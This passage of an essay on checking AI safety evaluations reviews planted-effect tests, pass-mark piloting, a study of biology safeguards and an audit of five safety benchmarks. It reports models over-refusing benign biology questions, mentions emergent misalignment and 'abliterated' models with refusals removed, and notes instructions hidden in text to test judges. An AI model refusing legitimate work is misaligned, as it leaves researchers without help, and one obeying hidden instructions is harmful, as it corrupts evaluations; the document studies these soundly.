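Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, does both. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated questions. One possible explanation is that the model can drift towards misbehaviour almost for free, because its training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) hardly rises in that direction. For a small step of size x away from the minimum, the loss rises roughly as

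L = c|x|^k, so log L = log c + k log|x|.

The exponent k is therefore the slope of a line on a logarithmic plot. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has k = 2, and a higher exponent means a flatter bottom. At x = 0.1, for example, x² is 0.01 but x⁴ is only 0.0001.

Every direction Nadaf measured had an exponent of about 2.00, which counts against the flat-direction explanation. But a faulty program that always returned 2 would have given the same result. Nadaf therefore gave the program an artificial curve with an exponent of 4, and it returned 4.00. This makes the null result informative, at least about departures from 2 that large. Testing the program on a curve with an exponent of 2.1 would show whether it could also detect a slight flattening.

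The study also shows why the choice of null matters. Nadaf found the patterns inside the model that distinguish a reckless author from a careful one, separately for medicine, finance, sports and code. Each set of patterns occupies 4 dimensions out of 5,120, so two random sets would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120), which a simulation confirmed. The real overlap between domains averaged 0.513.

That is far above chance, as estimated by the simulation with random patterns, but patterns for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. A high overlap could therefore mean only that the patterns look similar in every domain, as formal writing does. To rule out writing style, Nadaf ran a separate test that measured how much of the shared author pattern lay inside the shared style pattern. The result was 18%, below the 30% limit set in advance.

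The guard's makers can create a planted effect by deleting a category of harm from its instructions, which should raise the miss rate. For a null test, they can enter the same guard twice under different names. If one copy often scores better in the comparison, the comparison will also show false differences between real guards.

### Pilot, simulate and only then freeze

Freezing criteria in advance doesn't help if no instrument can meet them. Zhu and Zhang set both pass marks for their judge's stability tests before measuring how much such judges vary. The judge failed, and they concluded that no judge of that kind could have met either mark.

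The proposed remedy starts with a small pilot to measure the noise and the size of the differences that the instrument must detect. The evaluator then simulates the criterion many times. A healthy instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. The evaluator redesigns the criterion if it can't separate the two, and freezes it only once it can.

The requirement that 99 of 100 rankings match on replay shows what a simulation would have revealed. If each ranking matches independently with probability q, the chance of passing is

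q^100 + 100 × q^99 × (1 − q).

The next table applies this formula to agreement rates that Zhu and Zhang later measured or simulated, and adds a more lenient mark of 95 matches for comparison.

| Judge | Agreement per ranking | Chance of at least 99 matches | Chance of at least 95 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual commercial service | 80% | 5 in a billion | 0.002% |
| Most stable commercial service | 88% | 0.004% | 1.5% |
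| Private server with no other load | 98.7% | 63% | 99.8% |
| Five rankings combined (simulated) | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Nine rankings combined (simulated) | 99.9% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The figures are approximate because changed rankings tend to cluster in certain problems. Still, no judge that gave a single ranking came close to a 90% chance of passing at 99 matches. Zhu and Zhang suggest that combining five to nine rankings would let a judge pass a strict test of full rankings, but by this calculation a judge combining five would usually fail at 99 matches.

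The other pass mark was a correlation of 0.90 between repeated rankings of four nearly tied solutions. The simulations also fell far short of this one, with a median correlation of only 0.57 even at 500 samples per measurement.

Lowering a mark just so that something passes would be wrong. Zhu and Zhang advise matching the criterion to the claim. If the user needs only the judge's top choice, the test should measure whether that choice is stable. If the user needs the whole ranking, the evaluator has to pay for a better instrument. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have exposed both unreachable marks. The pilot that finally showed that the replay mark was unreachable cost about 3 yuan.

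### Checks that work without labels

Some evaluators have no labels to check, for example when a public agency has to choose between chatbots in a language with no safety benchmark. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose three substitutes. The score should clearly separate a safe model from an "abliterated" one, a version deliberately altered to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Differences between the tested models should account for more of the variation in scores than the choice of judge or auditor (the model that conducts the test conversations). Scores should also stay stable when the evaluator repeats the audit.

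Gautam and colleagues applied these checks to their own tool, SimpleAudit, with a set of Norwegian safety scenarios, and to another audit tool, Petri. Both passed, so the checks are better at rejecting a bad instrument than at choosing between two acceptable ones. An abliterated model is also easy to recognise, and a tool that recognises one may still be unable to rank two models that both refuse most dangerous requests.

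### Objections to gating

The checks on an instrument need checking too, but in practice this chain of checks is short, because the answer to a planted case doesn't depend on another judge. If an evaluator plants an exponent of 4 or a blank answer, anyone can see whether the instrument got it right. Checks can still fail. Zhu and Zhang had to abandon two runs because automatic safeguards in their own software let through input they couldn't interpret. Such a safeguard should stop the run instead. Childs also concedes that a set of checks can be too weak to detect a fault.

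The thresholds are also partly arbitrary. Caban points out that the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial" above 0.61, come from behavioural science and have no special authority for AI. His own minimum of 0.80 is also only a proposal. Zhu and Chang warn against copying their 20% limit on false alarms into other fields. Evaluators can reduce the problem by basing limits on the consequences of each error and by reporting whether another reasonable limit would change the verdict. For the guard's 20 safe cases, a different limit mostly wouldn't change the verdict, because no result could support any limit below 13.9%.

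A more serious danger is that people use the gate to dismiss bad news. A company could call every unwelcome result "not estimable" by claiming the instrument wasn't quite good enough. Childs calls this a possible "get-out-of-jail-free card" and replies that the rule works in both directions. A negative result from an instrument that has found planted effects is stronger evidence than an ordinary negative result. A log of every version and verdict would also expose a company that left an inconvenient test unvalidated.

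Childs tested this by regrading a set of rejected findings with a better instrument. None became a success, though about a quarter changed from "no" to "unknown". This is some evidence that the procedure doesn't automatically turn failures into successes, but it comes from one person and one round of regrading. An outside evaluator who applies the gate before seeing the results would protect better than a log.

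The gate can also become a formality if evaluators tick off the six checks and nobody examines them. Zhu and Chang warn of false assurance, and of refusals to score that fall mostly on rare conditions, so that nobody evaluates the system for the people affected. For example, an evaluator who finds too few Turkish cases to score could report "not estimable" for Turkish speakers year after year. Publishing the evidence for each check and listing who is missing from the test makes these problems harder to overlook.

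Finally, the gate limits only what the guard's makers can claim, so they can still act before they have a valid test. Waiting can be dangerous, because people may already be using an unprotected chatbot while the makers collect safe cases. The makers could install the guard for a small group of users, let people appeal against blocked answers and collect the missing cases from real traffic. They should decide beforehand what happens if the verdict is "not estimable", because otherwise whoever prefers to go ahead will treat it as permission.

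Cost is another reason to adapt the gate to the decision. Childs estimates that the two most useful checks, planting known successes and swapping the system under test, take a few percent of an evaluation budget. Childs is about 85% confident that most serious teams should adopt those two, but only 65% confident that the full set of six is worth its cost for most. A quick comparison between two prototypes probably doesn't need all six, while a decision to release a product to millions of people does.

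### Observed harm counts even if the gate fails

Suppose repeated runs of the guard disagree so often that the test fails its gate, but in one run the guard releases a working recipe for nerve gas. If an expert reads the recipe and confirms from the logs that the guard released it, the makers know the guard can release such recipes. They can't estimate how often this happens, but they can start fixing it. The failed gate doesn't weaken this finding, because it depends on one verified record and not on the score.

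A clean result from the same test is weaker evidence than a failure. A guard that can release nerve-gas recipes might easily have passed, so the pass barely changes the probability that the guard is safe. Discarding both results as "invalid" would treat them as equally uninformative and ignore the real warning from the failure.

This applies only to harm that someone has confirmed. A flag from an unreliable judge is part of the score, and a judge that flags many safe answers will produce warnings about any system. Evaluators should therefore read the flagged answers even when they can't use the totals, and report each confirmed harm separately from the rates.

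## What happened when safety studies applied such checks?

In July and August 2026, two small research projects published safety studies that included such checks. One tested safeguards for AI assistants that answer biology questions. The other tested whether five well-known safety benchmarks respond to the properties they are named after. In both, the checks kept the researchers from making most of the claims they might otherwise have made.

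### Separating the provider's refusals from the safeguard's

Some biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve medicine or help someone build a weapon. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examined safeguards that a company might add to a commercial model before offering it to biologists. The model's provider may refuse a request outright. If the model answers, the draft goes to the added safeguard, which can allow it, attach a warning, remove details or refuse. An overall refusal rate counts refusals from both the provider and the safeguard, so the company could credit its own safeguard with refusals that came from the provider.

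Mahato's main measure is selectivity, which is the share of dual-use requests on which the system intervenes minus the share of matched benign requests on which it intervenes. Any constant policy scores zero. Suppose there are n requests of each kind. The provider refuses r_D of the dual-use requests and r_B of the benign ones, and the safeguard then intervenes on a further g_D and g_B. The selectivity is

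S = (r_D − r_B)/n + (g_D − g_B)/n.

The first term belongs to the provider and the second to the safeguard.

In the main study, Mahato sent 47 matched groups of requests to two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was paired with each of three safeguards, making six configurations. One safeguard was a filter that scores fixed words and patterns, and the other two were language models acting as moderators. A configuration passed if the lower confidence bound on its selectivity was above zero and the upper bound on how often it intervened on ordinary biology questions was at most 20%. The plan required at least two configurations to pass, and exactly two did.

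| Model | Added safeguard | Selectivity of whole system | From provider | From safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini moderator | +51.1 | +55.3 | −4.3 | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Word filter | +55.3 | +55.3 | 0.0 | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude moderator | +10.6 | +55.3 | −44.7 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini moderator | +6.4 | 0.0 | +6.4 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Word filter | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 | Fail |
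| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude moderator | −72.3 | 0.0 | −72.3 | Fail |

The provider of Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 benign ones, a difference of (47 − 21)/47, or 55.3 points. No dual-use answer reached the safeguard, so the most it could contribute was zero. The Gemini moderator's −4.3 points come from two benign answers for which its reply was malformed, because Mahato counted a malformed reply to a benign request as an intervention.

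Gemini 2.5 Flash is the better test, because its provider refused nothing, which left all 47 dual-use answers for the safeguards to catch. The Gemini moderator and the word filter contributed 6.4 and 2.1 points, with lower bounds of −12.8 and −17.0, so neither contribution is distinguishable from zero. The Claude moderator's contribution was −72.3 points, mostly because 253 of its 354 replies on this model were malformed. Mahato counted these replies against the safeguard on both kinds of request, reasoning that a safeguard with unreadable replies has failed in practice.

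The gate required two passing configurations but allowed both to use the same model, so one provider's refusals counted twice. Mahato noticed this by separating the provider's share from the safeguard's after seeing the results. Without that analysis, the study would have met its own rule and seemed to confirm two working safeguards.

An earlier part of the study did find a safeguard that seemed to work. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the provider again refused none of the matched requests, the Claude moderator reached a selectivity of 59.6 points and intervened on only 3.3% of legitimate questions. But Mahato defined that analysis after inspecting outcomes, and the same moderator failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the finding justifies another test more than it justifies relying on the moderator.

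### Benign requests that resemble dangerous ones

The 20% limit in the main study applied to questions from LAB-Bench, a test of ordinary biology research skills. The provider refused 45% of the benign requests in the matched groups, which are closer to the dual-use requests. A biologist whose work is close to dual-use research would therefore have been refused much more often than the pass suggested.

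Mahato then took 104 new pairs of requests from another dataset and applied the limit to the benign request in each pair. The model was again Claude Opus 4.5, with the two safeguards that had passed.

| Added safeguard | Selectivity | Upper bound on benign interventions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini moderator | +48.1 | 51.8% | 20% |
| Word filter | +61.5 | 40.9% | 20% |

Selectivity stayed clearly positive, but both configurations failed the limit by a wide margin, which led to the verdict fixed in advance for that outcome, "not confirmed". The provider alone had refused 31 of the 104 benign requests (30%). An added safeguard can't reverse a refusal, so no safeguard could have passed. The Gemini moderator worsened the result by returning malformed replies on 11 more benign requests.

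The 104 pairs may also provide less information than 104 independent pairs would. The dataset began with 30 handwritten seeds, and a model generated variants of them. The dataset doesn't record which pairs share a seed, so Mahato couldn't correct for the similarity between those pairs.

Mahato also tried to repeat the test on a model from a different company. The plan allowed only one specific model, and the first request to the host returned a model-not-found error, so the test ended without any data. Mahato reports it as incomplete, with no evidence in either direction.

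### No judge was fit to read the answers

A safeguard can intervene without making the answer safer. For example, it can add a warning to a dangerous recipe but leave the recipe intact, or delete a harmless paragraph. Anyone claiming that a safeguard removed dangerous content has to compare the draft with what the user received.

An earlier version of the study made such a claim. Human raters scored how much usable detail the answers to harmful requests contained, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an added safeguard, the average fell from 0.225 to 0.089 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.335 to 0.195 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A simple instruction to be careful lowered Claude's average even more, to 0.005. These ratings covered only 18 held-out tasks, and the revised study doesn't use them as support. It instead uses language-model judges, which first had to pass a test of whether they could detect changes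 of a known kind.

The main qualification test consisted of 7,200 judgments by three judges. In 240 of the comparisons, Mahato added or removed one sentence giving a particular kind of practical detail, such as exact quantities or a source of supplies. The judge scored both versions on several qualities at once, and its score for the relevant quality should have moved in the right direction. In other comparisons, Mahato damaged a correct answer, changed only the formatting, or hid an instruction to the judge in the text.

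| Judge | Valid replies with evidence | Correct direction | Correct direction on worst quality | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | at least 98% | at least 90% | at least 80% | at most 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.0% | 59.4% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 36.1% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| o4-mini | 82.1% | 40.6% | 10.3% | 13.4% |

At least two judges had to qualify, and none did. The study therefore contains no estimate of how much dangerous content any safeguard removed.

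Some of the judges' errors came from how Mahato questioned them. On the same 240 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 223 of 480 judgments when it scored everything at once, and in 447 when Mahato asked only whether one answer contained more, less or the same amount of the relevant detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 63 to 379, and o4-mini from 102 to 425. A follow-up with 8,640 judgments on new answers confirmed that single questions and simple comparisons both help, though the best combination reached only 71.7% accuracy across the three judges. Accuracy fell to 42.5% when the judges also had to quote the changed sentence. More than half of their replies were then unusable, mostly because they broke the stricter format, but 97% of the usable ones were correct.

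The test sentences may have been flawed. Mahato used placeholders to keep them harmless, so a sentence about exact quantities might be an instruction to change an unnamed setting to an unnamed value. A judge could be correct to score such a sentence as adding no danger. Mahato acknowledges this and doesn't conclude that the judges can't assess real content. The failure does show that these judges, with these instructions, had not been shown to be reliable enough to support a claim about content.

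### How the claim shrank

The first row of the table gives the claim a company would like to make about its safeguard. Each later row removes the part of that claim left unsupported by one failed check.

| Problem | Strongest claim left |
|---|---|
| None yet | The added safeguard makes answers to dual-use requests less dangerous and rarely obstructs legitimate users |
| No judge qualified | The added safeguard intervenes more on dual-use requests than on benign ones and rarely obstructs legitimate users |
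| The provider accounted for the selectivity | The whole system intervenes more on dual-use requests than on benign ones and rarely obstructs legitimate users |
| Benign interventions exceeded the limit | The whole system intervenes more on dual-use requests than on benign ones |
| The test on another company's model never ran | A system built on Claude Opus 4.5 does so |
| Nobody knows which pairs share a seed | It does so on the requests in the test |

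The last claim is modest but well supported. Selectivity was positive on two separate sets of requests, and it stayed positive when Mahato replaced the usual confidence bound with a more conservative one. None of the claims is about whether the system reduces biological risk, which the study did not measure.

### An audit of five safety benchmarks

The other project set out to test whether scores on five safety benchmarks respond to the properties they are meant to measure, but it became a study of how such tests go wrong. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (toxic language), and XSTest (excessive refusal). The team ran 200 items from each benchmark on two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave ten combinations of benchmark and model.

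They edited each item in three ways. Format edits changed features such as capital letters or spacing. Meaning-preserving edits paraphrased the item. Attribute edits changed the property being tested, for example by replacing a safe XSTest prompt with its unsafe partner. A good benchmark should react strongly to the attribute edits and hardly at all to the others, so the team calculated

ratio = change from attribute edits / larger of the changes from the other two kinds,

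with the denominator set to at least 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A high ratio looks like evidence of validity. The team found that faults in its own software could produce a high ratio, or a low one, on their own.

### Five kinds of fault

One piece of code displayed the edited questions, and another prepared the text that the scorer used. The team had repaired only the first. A check on the repaired code showed that only 0.2% of format edits on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ had no effect, but none of the edits on either benchmark changed the text that the scorer used. The scores would have looked perfectly stable because the scorer was given the same text each time.

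An extractor that searched Qwen's TruthfulQA responses for the chosen option could read 44% of them and marked the other 56% wrong. An edit that changed a response's style could also affect whether the extractor could read it, so the measured change in score reflected the extractor more than the model.

In two cases, the scoring didn't follow the benchmark. Mistral scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs because it almost always preferred the more stereotypical sentence in each pair, which the software had treated as the correct answer. The score could be mistaken for near-perfect fairness. On TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first, and a model with a slight preference for early options scored 1.000.

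The team introduced a third scoring error while repairing the edits that had never reached the scorer. Their new ToxiGen scorer looked for two labels, toxic and non-toxic, among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common label. Format edits and paraphrases then did not change the score, while attribute edits changed it by exactly 0.2. With a denominator of 0.01, the ratio would have been 20, which would have looked excellent even though the score mostly did not depend on the model. The team found the error only by looking at the individual probabilities.

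To estimate a confidence interval, the team repeatedly drew random samples of the items and recalculated the ratio. The old software sampled the original and edited versions of each item separately instead of in pairs, which added noise to the difference between them. On a third model that the team later dropped, the ratio was about 9.5 and its interval was 26.4 wide. The evidence for this fault is weaker than for the others because the team never ran separate and paired sampling on the same data.

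**The ratio doesn't suit BBQ.** BBQ's attribute edits swap demographic groups, and a fair model should give the same answer after the swap. Qwen's score didn't change at all, which could mean that BBQ is insensitive or that Qwen is perfectly fair. Qwen may also have been close to guessing, since it got only 34% of these three-option questions right. Correcting the scorer couldn't settle this, because the answer depends on what the benchmark is supposed to show.

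After the repairs, seven of the ten combinations had different verdicts from before.

### Six checks and ten verdicts

The team turned these lessons into a gate with six checks:

1. At least 80% of the edits reach the scorer, and any extractor can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The score on unedited items beats a trivial baseline, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors.
3. Format edits or paraphrases change the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio doesn't depend on a tiny denominator.
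4. The confidence interval keeps each item's original and edited versions together.
5. The evaluator declares whether the benchmark's score should change or stay constant under attribute edits.
6. Every repair comes with an inspection of the scorer's output and an automatic test that would have caught the original fault.

The team had implemented the second, third and fourth checks fully and the first partly. The last two were only proposals.

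| Benchmark | Model | Unedited score | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 0.485 | 13.04 | Exploratory |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 0.520 | 8.33 | Exploratory |
| BBQ | Qwen | 0.340 | 0.00 | Failed |
| BBQ | Mistral | 0.425 | 0.34 | Ineligible |
| CrowS-Pairs | Qwen | 0.655 | 1.42 | Ineligible |
| CrowS-Pairs | Mistral | 0.670 | 1.40 | Ineligible |
| ToxiGen | Qwen | 0.785 | 8.17 | Scorer unvalidated |
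| ToxiGen | Mistral | 0.765 | 11.22 | Scorer unvalidated |
| XSTest | Qwen | 0.620 | 5.83 | Scorer unvalidated |
| XSTest | Mistral | 0.565 | 84.86 | Failed |

The highest ratio in the table, 84.86, failed two checks. Mistral's score on XSTest was too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the other edits changed it by only 0.012, so the ratio was large mainly because its denominator was tiny. The three "scorer unvalidated" results passed every implemented check, but nobody had compared their scorers with human judgments. XSTest's scorer, for example, recognised refusals by matching ten text patterns. In the ineligible combinations, the edits missed the scored text or didn't suit the ratio.

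None of the ten could have received the top verdict, "confirmatory", because it required all six checks and two of them didn't yet exist, as the team states. The result would have been the same however good or bad the five benchmarks were, so it is not evidence against any of them. The other four verdicts are more informative because each points to a different remedy, such as validating a scorer or choosing a different kind of edit.

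Even the two exploratory results deserve caution. For both models, the TruthfulQA attribute edits produced a change of 1.000. Average accuracy that starts near 0.5 can't change by that much, so the figure is presumably the share of items whose mark changed, which would mean that every item's mark did. An edit that reversed the answer key would produce the same pattern. The team had replaced an earlier edit that did reverse it, and a reader would want to see some of the items before trusting the new one. The ratio also ignores the direction of a change, so a high value doesn't show that the score moved the right way.

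### What the researchers fixed in advance

Mahato's later tests offer the stronger protection. Before inspecting any outcome, Mahato fixed the tasks, the models, the treatment of malformed replies and the rule for the verdict, and an outside service timestamped the plan. The timestamp proves that the plan existed by then and that any later change would be detectable, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the plan. In an earlier test of the judges, with 5,040 judgments, the analysis software compared overall scores where the plan called for the score on the relevant quality. Mahato reported the results both ways (no judge qualified under either), then ran the 7,200-judgment test on new answers with the corrected software.

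The benchmark team also wrote a plan but discovered two of the scoring errors afterwards, so it labels the later analyses exploratory. The plan included a human audit to check whether the ratio really measured sensitivity to the intended property. When the team dropped that audit, it followed a fallback rule in the plan and renamed the "construct sensitivity ratio" the "contrast selectivity ratio". The team weakened its claim because the check was missing, though readers would probably never have noticed if it had kept the old name.

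The researchers in both projects set their own thresholds. Mahato describes the pass marks for judges as design targets and didn't base them on a pilot. Zhu and Zhang would consider that a mistake, since their own unpiloted marks turned out to be unreachable. It seems less serious in Mahato's case, because no judge passed the earlier test even with much easier marks, including 60% for direction overall and 20% for the worst quality. Zhu and Zhang also recommend that a ranking test count only pairs far enough apart for the instrument to distinguish, which would have excluded 84% of the groups in their own sample. A similar rule for Mahato's judges would count only the edits that human readers agree add usable detail.

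The 20% limit on benign interventions is also a policy choice, and Mahato doesn't present it as an acceptable level of harm to legitimate users. The limit made no difference on the 104 pairs, where the provider alone exceeded it. The benchmark team calls its 0.02 minimum an engineering choice and found that values from 0.01 to 0.05 gave the same ten verdicts.

Both projects are small. Mahato worked alone, and the positive findings about selectivity in the planned tests come from one model's provider. The benchmark team used two small models, one prompt template and its own software, so its list of faults shows what can go wrong but not how often. Both projects used the benchmarks' published labels without asking people to check them.

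### Later work and institutional use

No outside team appears to have replicated either project. The nearest later work, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), is in a different field, cybersecurity. It checks every benchmark it audits for 15 kinds of failure, 120 combinations in all. It records separately whether each failure occurs and how much it changes the score, and it estimates the change only where a fair comparison is possible. Separating the two is sensible because a fault like the benchmark team's mismatched items can be obvious in the code even if nobody can measure its effect.

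*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a test of a single system, shows how researchers can set decision rules in advance with little effort. For one series of tests, the researchers saved the rules in a version-controlled repository 18 seconds before starting the run, and the results file recorded which version the run used. Any later change to the rules without a logged reason voids the decision gate. However, the researchers completed part of the formal approval afterwards, and they wrote the rules for an earlier series during its run, though before reading any results. A private repository is also weaker evidence than an outside timestamp because its owner can rewrite the history.

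Large institutions have adopted parts of this approach. Before it had results for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It then applied this limit on range and declined to treat any of its estimates for the model as robust. But no AI company or government institute appears to publish a full set of checks and pass marks before its safety results.

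Time and computing power are unlikely to be the main obstacle to such checks. The benchmark team used about 26 hours on a single graphics card. Mahato's test of 104 pairs ran in under eight minutes, and the 7,200 judgments took about two and a half days. These are small amounts compared with the effort of training and testing a leading model.
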